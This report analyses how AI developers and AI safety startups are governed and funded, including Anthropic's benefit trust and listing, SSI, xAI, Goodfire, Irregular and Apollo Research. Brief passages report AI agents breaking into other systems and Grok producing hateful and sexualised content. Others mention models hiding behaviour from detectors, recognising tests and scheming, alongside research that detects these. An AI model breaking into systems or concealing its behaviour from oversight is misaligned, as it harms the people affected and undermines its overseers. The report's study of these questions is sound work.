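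The listing made it easier for outsiders to sue over how the directors balance their duties. The stake they need fell from about $19bn of shares at the May valuation to $2m, or about 24,100 shares at $83 each. An investor could now bring a case for spending either too much or too little on safety.

### Who can override the trust

Originally, a supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who helped to design the trust, called this a failsafe for shareholders. The supermajority required would increase as Anthropic's technology grew more powerful and the company learned how well the trust worked.

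Outsiders could not check the details of this rule. In October 2026 the blogger loops searched the company's charter, found no clause that let shareholders override the trust, and presumed that the rule was in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, similarly complained that the trust's terms were undisclosed while Anthropic was already trying to attract stock market investors.

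The trust can still be overruled after the listing, but apparently by different people. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the founders can overrule it if employees agree, presumably through the employees' Class E shares. It is less clear whether the older supermajority rule also remains. If it does, and if it counts general votes, outside shareholders could not use it without the founders, because all the Class A shares together carry only 49.9% of those votes.

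Investors and insiders would have different reasons to override the trustees. A pension fund that owns 0.1% of Anthropic cares mostly about the share price. The founders and employees own shares too, but many of them joined because they worried about AI, and they know far more about the models. They might side with the trustees over a real danger, but they might also be more confident than outsiders that their own work is safe. At OpenAI in 2023, the staff defeated the board with Microsoft's help.

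### The founders' pledges

Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away most of what they would gain from a higher share price. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $19.9bn at the listing price of $83, and together they own roughly 10% of the company. Lichtenberg describes the pledge as 80% of each founder's Anthropic equity, while Ortutay describes it as 80% of their wealth. If it covers only the equity, the founders would give away about $112bn in total at the listing price and keep about $4bn each.

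The special share would let the founders keep control even if they gave away equity. If they kept only a fifth of their present shares, they would own about 2% of Anthropic and still hold 50.1% of the general vote. A donation might not transfer the shares' ordinary votes either. Rijo reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, votes the shares of two charities.

Anthropic has also put 846.8 million non-voting shares into a Public Benefit Fund. The shares make up about 5% of the company and were worth about $70bn at the listing price. The fund has wide discretion, since it can give to nonprofits or support Anthropic's mission in other ways.

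These pledges reduce the founders' personal financial reason to hurry. If the share price rose by 10%, each founder's stake would gain about $2bn, but a founder who kept the pledge would retain only about $400m. The other $1.6bn would go to causes the founder cares about, which some founders may value more than extra personal wealth. Charitable giving therefore gives decision-makers a respectable reason to want a high share price, as it does at the OpenAI Foundation.

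### Fried and Reiter's case against mission guardians

Most critics of mission guardians expect them to be too weak. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, accept that danger and add another, which is that guardians may use their power badly and hurt the very cause they are supposed to protect. Their argument runs as follows:

1. OpenAI and Anthropic raise billions of dollars from people who want a profit, then let other people decide how much of that profit to sacrifice for humanity.

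2. Nobody can measure "the benefit of humanity" as they measure profit, so a company cannot pay guardians according to how well they protect it. The guardians choose their own successors and answer to no one else.

3. They may therefore do too little. Founders, investors, business partners and staff with shares all push for growth, and guardians gain nothing by resisting.

4. For the same reason, they may do too much. They bear none of the cost of a bad decision, and investors cannot remove them for it.

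5. If investors can dismiss the guardians, they can limit the damage. But guardians who know this will also be slower to protect the public when protection is expensive.

The evidence for the fourth step comes mainly from the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. The consumer goods group Unilever bought the company in 2000 and agreed to leave the brand's social mission to an independent board. Unilever kept control of finance and operations and filled two of the 11 board seats. The other nine directors chose their own successors, and Unilever could not remove them.

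The arrangement worked without open conflict for about 20 years. The independent directors say their objections saved a Vermont factory in 2008. In July 2021, against Unilever's wishes, they had Ben & Jerry's announce that it would not renew the licence of the company that made and sold its ice cream in Israel, because that company also sold in the occupied Palestinian territories. Boycotts of Unilever followed, several US states sold their Unilever investments, and the directors and Unilever went to court. Unilever's chief executive resigned, and the group lost billions of dollars in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth.

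The directors did not get what they wanted either. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently, and in 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream businesses. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble" because the directors harmed investors and achieved the opposite of their aim. They put OpenAI's 2023 crisis in the same category because the board nearly wiped out the investors and some of the most safety-minded researchers later left to start rival companies.

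Anthropic looks safer to Fried and Reiter because its investors had what they call a "kill switch", meaning the supermajority rule. An invented example shows what such a switch can and cannot do. Suppose that dismissing the trustees would cost investors $20bn through bad publicity and lost staff, so they would do it only if a decision by the trustees cost them more than that:

| What the trustees bring about | Cost to investors | Harm prevented | What investors do |
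|---|---|---|---|
| Short delay over a real danger | $5bn | $50bn | Accept it |
| Long delay over a real danger | $40bn | $400bn | Dismiss the trustees |
| Long delay over an imaginary danger | $40bn | Nothing | Dismiss the trustees |

Investors who look only at their own costs will use the switch to stop an expensive safety measure, whether it is a mistake or provides real protection. The trustees therefore keep real power only over safety measures that are cheaper for investors to keep than to remove.

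The evidence for "doing too much" is thin, since Fried and Reiter know of only three companies with guardians of this kind, and both failures come from two of them. Fried also served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. Successes are harder to see than public fights, because a guardian who quietly talks managers out of a bad idea leaves almost no trace. Even at Ben & Jerry's, where there was one bad episode, the arrangement held for some 20 years, and a factory may also count in its favour. It is also hard to say how much of Unilever's lost value was due to the dispute.

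For an AI company, releasing a dangerous model may be a more serious error than delaying a safe one. Investors who think a delay is foolish can argue for ending it later, though the company may have lost customers by then, but nobody can reliably take back a dangerous model once other people have copied it. If so, a structure that makes guardians slightly too cautious may still benefit the public overall, although an investor could reasonably refuse to pay for it.

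Fried and Reiter's paper dates from May 2026, before the founders received their special share. If outside investors can no longer use the switch without the founders, the paper now offers investors less reassurance. Trustees now have less to fear from shareholders and more reason to stay on good terms with the founders and staff.

### Replies from the trust's designers and others

Morley and colleagues anticipated several of these objections three years before Fried and Reiter wrote. They were Anthropic's lawyers, so their account is also a defence of their own work. They intended the trustees to be at least partly accountable. The trustees must consult the company about new appointments and face reappointment by their peers every year. The company, or shareholders who have held enough shares for long enough, can also take them to court.

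The designers also argued that profit and safety rarely conflict. They reported that the founders believed Anthropic could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales. On this view, the trust is for the rare conflicts, and because it seldom has to act, it can share most of the investors' aims. The designers called the trust "a kind of modest experiment".

Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test would come when public benefit became costly. Gadinis thinks the openness that comes with a listing could restrain Anthropic as strongly as its formal structure does, because listed companies have to publish more and many people will ask questions. Investors may ask mainly about revenue, but journalists and regulators can read the same documents for other purposes.

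Gadinis also used Elon Musk's 2022 bid for Twitter to illustrate the purpose of the public benefit form. Musk offered so much that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. A public benefit corporation's directors could consider other factors. At Anthropic, a hostile bidder would also have to persuade the founders, who hold most of the general vote.

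### Three decisions that tested Anthropic

Anthropic had a working version of Claude in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. It kept the model for safety research and released Claude to the public only in March 2023, saying it had not wanted to speed up the race to build more capable AI. The delay probably cost Anthropic money, because ChatGPT became the product that most people associated with AI.

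The trust could not have influenced this decision to wait, because it did not exist yet. Anthropic's *The Long Term Benefit Trust* dates the trust's special shares to a later funding round, which closed in 2023. The decision fits better with the idea that patient early backers allow a company to wait, though a young company with an untried model and no sales team may also have had ordinary reasons to do so. The delay did little to slow the AI race once ChatGPT was out.

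In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US defence department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. It argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons and that mass surveillance threatened basic freedoms. Officials wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose and argued that a supplier should not decide which military operations are acceptable. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, then sanctioned Anthropic under two supply-chain laws, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*.

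Anthropic's contract with the department was worth up to $200m, or about 1% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The sanctions threatened much more revenue, because companies that work for the department also buy Claude. Anthropic held its position, and in May private investors paid $65bn for new shares. Investors did not force Anthropic, whose sales were growing fast, to give up a costly principle. Perhaps they did not want to, since the refusal may have won it some customers and recruits. But management made this decision, so it does not show whether the trustees could impose one that management opposed. The decision also concerned how customers use Claude, not how fast Anthropic builds the next model.

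In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, Anthropic promised to pause the development of more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped the promise to pause on its own. It argued that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the careful one could no longer do useful research on the most advanced models. Instead, it promised to publish goals for its safety work and regular reports on risk.

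Critics read the change as proof that a voluntary promise lasts only until it becomes expensive. Anthropic's reason, that rivals might not stop, is hard to dismiss, but it was just as true when the company made the promise in 2023. By the time of the change, the models were closer to the point at which the promise might apply, and a pause would have cost more money.

Anthropic takes the same position in its prospectus. Mowshowitz reads it to mean that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will slow down only if the whole industry does. He also finds that Anthropic centres its business plan on AI that helps build its successors, and warns that it will lose to its rivals without it. He thinks the company plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety in the filing, partly to sound like a normal company.

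The trust gained the right to elect four of the seven directors in the same month that Anthropic dropped its promise, and it did not prevent the change. The trustees may have agreed with the company's reasons. Anthropic named competition as its motive, and nobody has shown that an investor asked for the change. But competition and investors' needs are hard to separate, because Anthropic owes suppliers $70.7bn in a single year and cannot easily let a rival take its customers.

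### Whether early funders helped to start another competitor

Some people who worry about AI blame Tallinn, Moskovitz and other safety-minded backers for funding Anthropic's start. They argue that the money produced another well-run competitor, gave OpenAI and Google a new reason to hurry, and drew talented safety researchers into a company that builds the technology they fear. The business plan in the prospectus makes this criticism stronger than it was in 2021.

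Anthropic's defenders reply that powerful AI was coming anyway, so it is better to have a careful company among the leaders. Such a company can study the most advanced models, show that safeguards are practical and set habits that others copy. Anthropic's interpretability research and its decision to give METR access similar to an employee's support this reply. Fried and Reiter are less hopeful about the effect on other companies, because they expect firms without guardians to take any profitable opportunity that a guarded firm gives up for its mission.

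The early backers' responsibility depends on what would have happened without them. The first $124m was less than a thousandth of the $141bn that Anthropic had raised by October 2026. Early money matters more than its share of the total, because a company needs it to start before it can raise the rest. But the founders had led important work at OpenAI and could probably have found ordinary venture capital. Anthropic would then still exist, but its investors might have been less willing to let it hold back its first product.

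The early backers can also use their gains to pay for safety work elsewhere. Tallinn, for example, is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has helped METR. This is a benefit, although it comes from the success of a company whose growth is part of what METR has to assess.

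## Safe Superintelligence and xAI

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) and xAI are AI developers with no mission guardian. Each has a founder who helped start OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded SSI in 2024, and Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023. Venture investors gave each company billions of dollars. SSI has spent more than two years on private research without selling anything. xAI released a chatbot within its first year and soon gave up its legal duty to consider the public interest.

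### A promise to keep commercial pressure out

Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross, who had led AI work at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI. They promised a single product, a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people. In its founding statement, SSI claimed that its business model left safety, security and progress "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". The founders planned to advance AI's capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead, but they named nobody outside the company to check that they did so.

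A company without customers has no users waiting for the next version and no sales target to meet. It can also use nearly all its chips for research. Sutskever made this argument to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, when SSI had raised $3bn. He said rivals had raised far more but spent much of it on running models for customers and on the engineers and sales staff a product needs. Patel replied that OpenAI reportedly spent $5bn to $6bn a year on experiments alone. At that rate, SSI's $3bn would last six or seven months.

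Without customers, SSI depends on investors for all its money. Gross, then chief executive, told reporters in September 2024 that he wanted backers who would accept "a couple of years doing R&D" before a product reached the market, according to Business Day (2024). SSI has raised money three times:

| Date | Amount | Valuation | Main investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $1bn | $5bn | Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia Capital, DST Global, SV Angel, NFDG |
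| Spring 2025 | $2bn | $32bn | Greenoaks, with Alphabet and Nvidia investing at about the same time |
| July 2026 | $5bn (reported) | Not disclosed | Nvidia |

These rounds add up to $8bn, the total given in FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026). 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026) reports that the data company PitchBook counted $7bn before Nvidia's latest investment. That total is hard to reconcile with Sutskever's $3bn. Wallstreetcn's *报道：英伟达将向Ilya Sutskever的AI研究实验室投资50亿美元* attributes the $5bn figure to Bloomberg's unnamed sources. Nvidia (2026) called its investment substantial but did not give the amount.

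SSI had ten employees when it raised its first $1bn, according to ITPro's *OpenAI's former chief scientist just raised $1bn for a new firm*. By August 2026 it had more than 50, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). In that time it released no model, product or research paper. In about October, FutureSearch gave SSI an 8% chance of releasing or announcing anything before the end of 2026.

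SSI keeps its research secret, so the public cannot check the founders' promise. The company may have done excellent safety research or very little, and it has published nothing that would help other developers make their models safer. The chip supplier Nvidia says it saw some of the research before it invested.

### Patience or reputation

SSI's investors have waited more than two years without the company earning any revenue. That counts against the simplest version of the crowding-out claim, that venture capital always forces a quick product. But two years is short by venture standards, and funds that back drug companies often wait years for a first sale. A better test of the claim would come late in a fund's life, or after a fall in AI valuations.

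According to FutureSearch, Meta tried to buy SSI in June 2025 and failed. Gross left for Meta, and Sutskever became chief executive. In a message to staff and investors, Sutskever wrote that the company was flattered by the interest but "focused on seeing our work through". A sale at the $32bn valuation would have given the first investors about six times their money within a year. They either preferred to wait or could not force a sale, and outsiders cannot tell which without knowing who held the votes.

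Few founders could have raised money on these terms. Axios' *Ilya Sutskever's AI startup raises more than $1 billion* (2024) attributes the size of the first round to the founders' pedigree. Gross, SSI's chief executive, was on both sides of the deal because he ran one of the investors, the partnership NFDG, with Nat Friedman. The second round also depended heavily on Sutskever's record of predicting where AI would go next, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says*.

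Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI in talks to be valued at $20 billion* (2025) reported that SSI was discussing a valuation of at least $20bn for that round in early February 2025. Eleven days later the figure was $30bn, according to Fortune (2025), although SSI had no revenue that could explain the increase.

FutureSearch places SSI in a wave of "neolabs", billion-dollar startups founded by researchers who left the big AI companies. Other founders can therefore raise money as Sutskever did, but they also made their names at leading laboratories. Their startups offer investors a small chance of an enormous gain, which suits the power law described earlier. An unknown team that wanted two quiet years to build better tests for dangerous models would have neither that reputation nor such a large possible gain to offer investors.

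### How a high valuation postpones the demand for returns

A valuation is the price of a whole company implied by the sale of a small part of it. If the $5bn valuation included the new money, the first investors bought 20% of SSI for their $1bn. The second round reduced their stake to 18.75%, which was worth $6bn at the new price. The investors' fund managers could report a sixfold gain in about seven months, so they had little reason to complain that SSI had no product. But they had received no cash, and the gain would last only as long as someone was willing to pay that price.

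Investors in the second round need a far larger success. For them to triple their money, SSI must be worth $96bn, or more if it sells further shares in the meantime. If they think it has a one in ten chance of succeeding and will otherwise be worth nothing, success must return 30 times their money for the average return to be three times. SSI would then have to be worth $960bn. Private investors valued Anthropic at almost exactly that in May 2026, but Anthropic had billions of dollars of revenue.

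Each new round at a higher price makes earlier investors more comfortable and adds investors who are aiming for a higher valuation. The money raised also makes a modest success less attractive to the founders. If investors in all three rounds have the usual right to get their money back first, a $10bn sale would return $8bn to them and leave $2bn for everyone else. Founders and staff may then want to hold out for a huge outcome as much as their investors do.

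Nvidia can wait longer than a venture fund because it also sells computers to SSI. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, reports that the deal should increase SSI's computing power tenfold within 12 months. If SSI spent the whole $5bn on Nvidia's systems and Nvidia kept half after costs, Nvidia would recover $2.5bn even if its SSI shares became worthless. Alphabet has a similar interest. According to Reuters, its cloud business agreed in April 2025 to sell SSI large numbers of Google's own AI chips, which SSI was then using for most of its research.

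There are some signs that SSI's investors want to see progress. In August 2026, Globes reported an unsourced estimate that some of SSI's backers were pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a launch. Globes lists Nvidia, Alphabet, Sequoia and Greenoaks among the backers. The report came almost two years after Gross asked for "a couple of years". Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides owns shares in SSI, said publicly that a first model was days away. No launch followed, so if investors were pressing Sutskever, he could still resist.

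Sutskever had already become less sure of his plan. When Patel asked whether SSI still intended to go straight to superintelligence, he answered "maybe". He still liked avoiding the market's "rat race", but he now put more weight on releasing AI gradually, because people struggle to imagine powerful AI until they see it. He also thought the work might take longer than expected. He did not mention investors. An early release could help the public understand powerful AI, but it would also give SSI revenue and investors a way to value their shares, so outsiders would find it hard to tell whether public or commercial reasons had mattered more.

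### xAI's fourteen months as a benefit corporation

Musk incorporated xAI in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's version of a public benefit corporation. Its stated purpose included having a positive effect on society and the environment. By 9 May 2024, the company had ended that status without announcing it.

The public learned of the change 15 months later, in August 2025, when CNBC reported on Nevada state company records. Anyone could have requested these records, but apparently few people had. By that time Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable purpose, and as late as May 2025 his lawyers in that case had described xAI as a public benefit corporation.

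Less than three weeks after xAI stopped being a public benefit corporation, it announced that it had raised $6bn. The timing suggests that investors may have wanted a simpler company, but nobody has shown that they asked for one. Anthropic raised billions of dollars as a public benefit corporation, so AI investors do not generally refuse to fund such companies. Musk may also have wanted more freedom.

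xAI grew very fast as an ordinary company. Investors valued it at about $51bn in its last funding round before February 2025, according to Fortune. In March 2025 it merged with X, the social network that Musk also owned, and in February 2026 SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought the combined business in a deal that valued it at $250bn. SpaceX has since listed on the stock market, and Musk controls it through shares with extra votes. xAI's early investors thus had a route to cash about three years after the company began, while SSI's are still waiting.

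### xAI's safety record beside these dates

| Period | Legal form and ownership | Safety policies and incidents |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to May 2024 | Benefit corporation controlled by Musk | Releases Grok, its chatbot, but no safety framework |
| May 2024 to March 2025 | Ordinary company | Publishes a draft safety framework in February 2025 |
| March 2025 to February 2026 | Ordinary company, merged with X | Misses its deadline for the final framework, then publishes it in August 2025. Grok causes three public scandals |
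| Since February 2026 | Part of SpaceX | Regulators continue to investigate Grok's images |

The draft framework of February 2025 applied only to future models, and xAI promised a revised version within three months. In May 2025, soon after that deadline passed, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into answers on unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. In July Grok praised Hitler, and xAI apologised and blamed another change to the instructions. A day after those posts, xAI released Grok 4, its most capable model at the time, without a safety report. It published the report and the final framework in August.

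The third scandal began around the end of 2025, when X users had Grok alter photographs of real women, and some children, to show them in sexualised poses or very little clothing. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and the European Union opened investigations. xAI then restricted the feature. In January 2026, while the scandal was still in the news, xAI announced that it had raised another $20bn from investors.

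The order of events does not show that giving up its benefit corporation status made xAI less safe. The company published both versions of its safety framework only after dropping that status. Its products also reached far more people in 2025 than in 2023, which gave them more chances to cause harm. Under either legal form, pressure from governments and competitors could explain the new policies, and haste could explain the incidents.

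Investors are not an obvious cause of the incidents either, because a chatbot that praises Hitler drives away business customers and advertisers. Musk had complained publicly that Grok's answers relied too much on mainstream media and had promised to change them, so his own preferences are at least as likely to have influenced the July episode. Investors kept funding xAI afterwards, which removed one reason for him to be more careful.

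### Two founders with some of the same investors

Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia Capital invested in both xAI, which released products quickly, and SSI, which released nothing. This suggests that the founder's plan affected each company's pace more than the type of investor did. Both plans offered the chance of an enormous gain, so the comparison cannot show how the same investors would treat a founder who wanted to stay small.

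Founder control can protect safety work from investors, but it leaves that work dependent on one person's judgement. Sutskever apparently turned down a takeover and let a rumoured launch date pass. He could also abandon his original plan, and no trust or charity has a published right to object. At xAI, founder control removed a possible restraint on Musk, who wanted to move fast. Investors backed both men knowing broadly what they intended to do.

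xAI's benefit status might have restrained Musk very little even if he had kept it. From 2024 xAI ran gas turbines to power its data centre in Memphis, and residents complained about air pollution. The directors would have had to consider those residents, but the residents could not have sued. Musk also had great influence over both the directors who would weigh the public interest and the shareholders who could vote to remove it.

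A legal purpose of this kind is a stronger safeguard when someone other than the founder must agree to give it up. At Anthropic, the trust would have some say because it helps choose the board, which must propose any such change. At xAI, no one other than the founder had to agree, and the company did not have to tell its customers that it had given up the purpose.

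## Companies that sell AI safety for profit

Some companies hope to reach a large exit by selling safety work, whereas the crowding-out claim assumes that such work makes a large exit less likely. Goodfire studies how AI models work internally, and Irregular tests whether models can hack other systems or be hacked themselves. In 2026 investors valued Goodfire at $1.25bn, and Irregular was seeking money at a valuation of $1.5bn. Investors will clearly pay for some safety research, but customers want certain kinds much more than others. Both companies must also grow a great deal to justify these valuations.

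### Goodfire

Goodfire describes itself as a public benefit corporation based in San Francisco. Its co-founder and chief scientist, Tom McGrath, previously led a research team at Google DeepMind. It has raised $207m in three rounds, about 25 times what METR spent in 2024:

| Round | Amount | Lead investor | Other investors include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed, 2024 | $7m | Lightspeed | Menlo Ventures, Juniper Ventures, Mythos Ventures |
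| Series A, 2025 | $50m | Menlo Ventures | Anthropic, Lightspeed, B Capital |
| Series B, February 2026 | $150m | B Capital | Juniper Ventures, Salesforce Ventures, Eric Schmidt |

Goodfire closed its second round, a $50M Series A, less than a year after its founding, according to *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. Few grant-makers could have matched that pace. Even Coefficient's largest grant to Epoch AI was less than half the size of Goodfire's Series A.

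One method that Goodfire's researchers helped to develop uses a second neural network, called a sparse autoencoder, to split an AI model's internal activity into parts that people can label, such as a topic or a habit of speech. Goodfire sells a platform that lets customers find such parts, change them and watch them while the model is in use. Its partners include Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, a biology research centre.

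Two results from Goodfire show what customers might pay for. *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* reports that the company halved a language model's hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) by detecting the unwanted behaviour inside the model and using that signal in training. Goodfire also examined a medical model built by the company Prima Mente and found a new class of biological markers for detecting Alzheimer's disease.

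The first result is useful for safety and for sales, but a model trained to avoid a detector may learn to hide the behaviour instead of dropping it. Safety researchers want to use the same detectors to catch deception, and heavy commercial use in training could make them less reliable for this. The second result is valuable science but has little to do with controlling dangerous AI.

Goodfire still publishes research with no obvious buyer, including recent work on how to detect when a model recognises that it is being tested and why larger models learn more than smaller ones.

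A failure at OpenAI then raised the price of this expertise. OpenAI's leaders, including Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand why its agents had broken into other systems. OpenAI explored buying Goodfire for more than $5bn, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. If the $1.25bn valuation included the new money, the Series B investors bought 12% of Goodfire for $150m. At $5bn, that stake would be worth $600m, four times what they paid less than a year earlier.

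If OpenAI bought Goodfire, it could use Goodfire's methods on some of the world's most capable models, but its competitors could end up without them. Because Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, its board could weigh that loss and refuse the highest offer. The MPower ruling makes such a refusal easier to defend in court.

### Irregular

Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded Irregular in Israel in 2023, under the name Pattern Labs. The company tests how useful a model would be to an attacker and how well the model withstands attack, according to SecurityWeek's *Irregular Raises $80 Million for AI Security Testing Lab*. Its exercises range from getting past antivirus software to running a whole offensive operation without human help.

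Irregular announced its first $80m in September 2025. CTech reports that the venture firm Sequoia invested $30m, then joined Redpoint and others in a second round of about $50m a few weeks later. A source close to the deal said it valued Irregular at $450m (Brandom, 2025, *Irregular raises $80 million to secure frontier AI models*). Irregular (2025) said it had already reached "millions in annual revenue" and was working with OpenAI and Anthropic. It planned to spend the money on defensive systems, testing infrastructure and security tools, according to SiliconANGLE's *Irregular raises $80M to set AI security standards for frontier models* (2025).

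Developers have cited Irregular's tests in the safety reports they publish with new models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3. Irregular also publishes SOLVE, a method for scoring the difficulty of hacking challenges. The public therefore gets some benefit from work that developers paid for, although the developer decides how much of a private test to report.

A year later Irregular was raising money at more than three times its earlier valuation. Gilad (2026), in *הסטארט-אפ שהמודלים "ברחו לו" בדרך לגיוס בשווי של 1.5 מיליארד ד'*, names the lead investors as Thrive Capital, also a major investor in OpenAI, and Greenoaks, which had already backed SSI. Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026) places Irregular at the centre of hacking allegations against four of its customers (Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google), but the allegations evidently did not deter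 the prospective investors.

Investors who buy at $1.5bn and want to triple their money need Irregular to be worth $4.5bn. If the market valued it at ten times its yearly revenue, it would need sales of $450m a year. Split equally among those four customers, that would be about $112m each, or nearly 14 times METR's spending in 2024. So Irregular will probably have to sell to banks, hospitals and other users of AI as well as to the companies that build the models. These users have real security problems, but they are mostly separate from the question of whether a new model is too dangerous to release.

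### Nonprofits that became companies

Apollo Research tests AI models for scheming, which is when a model hides its real aims while pursuing them. It began in 2023 under a fiscal sponsor, a charity that lends its legal status to other projects. Its donors included Coefficient. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation.

Apollo Research (2026) explains that demand for its tests was growing quickly and that a nonprofit would struggle to keep up. It also thinks safety research needs to become far larger, and expects AI safety to be a big market that it can help shape. It raised a first round of venture money to build products, starting with software that monitors AI coding agents. Philanthropy still pays for its governance work and part of its research.

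The venture firm 50Y led Apollo's funding round, and several funds interested in AI safety joined. Investors offered more money than Apollo wanted, so it could choose among them. It may not have that choice if it needs a much larger sum later.

Apollo has reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and may put Apollo's mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement. The other directors can outvote him on the current board of three, and could outvote two mission directors if the board grows to six. Anthropic's trust, by contrast, elects three directors on its own and nominates a fourth.

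The new company also had an outside firm value the intellectual property it wanted from the nonprofit, then bought the property at that price. Without such a payment, investors would have received for free what donors had funded.

Luthien, a much smaller safety group, made the same change for more immediate reasons. It had joined Seldon Lab, a programme for young AI safety companies that accepts only for-profit organisations. Luthien also complains that grants arrive too slowly for a market where programmers increasingly use AI agents, and it was still waiting for the US tax authority to make donations to it deductible. A funder's rule therefore helped determine Luthien's legal form, even though that funder was set up to support safety work.

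Luthien's charter allows for a director chosen by a mission guardian, but the founders have postponed the appointment without setting a date. For now they protect the mission themselves, with shares that carry seven votes each. If every other share carries one vote, they could outvote all other shareholders while owning just over an eighth of the company. This would let them stop investors from changing the mission, but no other shareholders could outvote the founders if they decided to abandon it themselves.

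### Which safety problems have a buyer

A company will normally pay to prevent losses it would suffer itself. Suppose an AI product has a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that costs the world $10tn. The expected harm is $1bn a year. But if its maker is worth $10bn, it cannot lose more than that, so its own expected loss is $1m a year. A tool that removed the danger would be worth $1bn a year to the world, but the company would have a financial reason to pay no more than $1m a year for it.

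The same reasoning gives very different results for other kinds of safety work:

| Safety problem | Who might pay | Why the market is strong or weak |
|---|---|---|
| Security of AI agents | Any business that uses them | A break-in costs the business money |
| Monitoring and reliability | Businesses that use AI for important work | Mistakes lose customers and waste staff time |
| Compliance | Businesses that a law covers | Sales depend on it, but only where the law is strict |
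| Tests for dangerous abilities | A few large developers | They need the results, but they are few and can do the tests themselves |
| Rare catastrophes | Hardly anyone privately | Most of the loss would fall on other people |
| Theory of how to control very capable AI | Hardly anyone privately | Competitors can use a published idea without paying |
| Findings that embarrass a developer | Not that developer | The public benefits and the developer pays |

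Sales are growing fastest among the companies near the top of the table. Rein Security, an Israeli company that secures AI agents, says its revenue grew eightfold between January and October 2026 (Orbach, 2026, *Rein Security raises $25 million Series A*). Its revenue may still be small if it started from a very low base, but the growth helped it raise $25m from investors. In the autumn, OpenAI was in early talks to buy Trail of Bits, which finds and fixes flaws in open-source software, as part of an effort to build its own cybersecurity business, according to The Information's *OpenAI Eyes Acquisition That Could Boost Cybersecurity Business*.

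The boundary between these categories can move. Before the summer of 2026, few companies would have paid billions of dollars to learn why an AI agent misbehaves. A law that made developers pay for the harm they cause would also lead them to spend more on preventing rare disasters, though no court could collect $10tn from a company worth $10bn. Compulsory insurance or a legal duty to buy tests would go further, because neither depends on how much the company could pay after a disaster.

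### The argument for more safety startups

AE Studio, a software consultancy that also does alignment work, makes the fullest case for for-profit safety companies in *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups*. Alignment means getting AI systems to do what people want. AE Studio argues that investors have far more money than donors, and that many would back safety work if they could do so by investing in a company. It also argues that successful companies would produce experienced teams and wealthy employees, some of whom would later fund other safety projects.

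Customers would give a startup a quick and fairly reliable signal of whether its tool works, which a grant report cannot. Alignment as a whole is too large a problem for anyone to measure progress on it, but a startup can choose a smaller problem, sell a solution and see whether people renew their contracts. AE Studio concedes in a footnote that this signal is weak because customers ground a company in society's perception of reality and not in reality itself. For example, a hospital can tell whether a model makes fewer mistakes, but not whether a much more capable model would deceive it.

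AE Studio also expects startups to try expensive ideas that are unlikely to work and that cautious funders avoid. Investors who accept that most companies will fail may suit such research well, provided that a success can make money. This argument does not apply to theoretical work that anyone can copy, however brilliant it is.

The consultancy has an interest in this conclusion. In its post, it invites investors to hear about deals and engineers to work for it, and thanks Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, among others, for feedback. But Goodfire's history supports the claim about capital. The company raised $207m for interpretability, some of which pays for basic research, and hired sought-after researchers. An investor's essay by Glein, Tu and Sirenko lists recruits from DeepMind, OpenAI and Apollo Research.

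The last name on that list illustrates a drawback, since a researcher who moves from one safety group to another does not enlarge the field. The move may still give that person more computing power and better colleagues.

### The pull towards more capable models

Sceptics expect customer demand to push safety companies towards capabilities research, which makes AI models able to do more. Capable models earn more money than safe but mediocre ones. Better test results are also much easier to demonstrate than good behaviour in situations nobody has tried. Because the boundary between the two kinds of research is blurred, a team can gradually move into capabilities work while sincerely believing that it still works on safety. OpenAI began with a promise to benefit humanity and became a seller of popular products, and it is hard to name a company that moved in the opposite direction.

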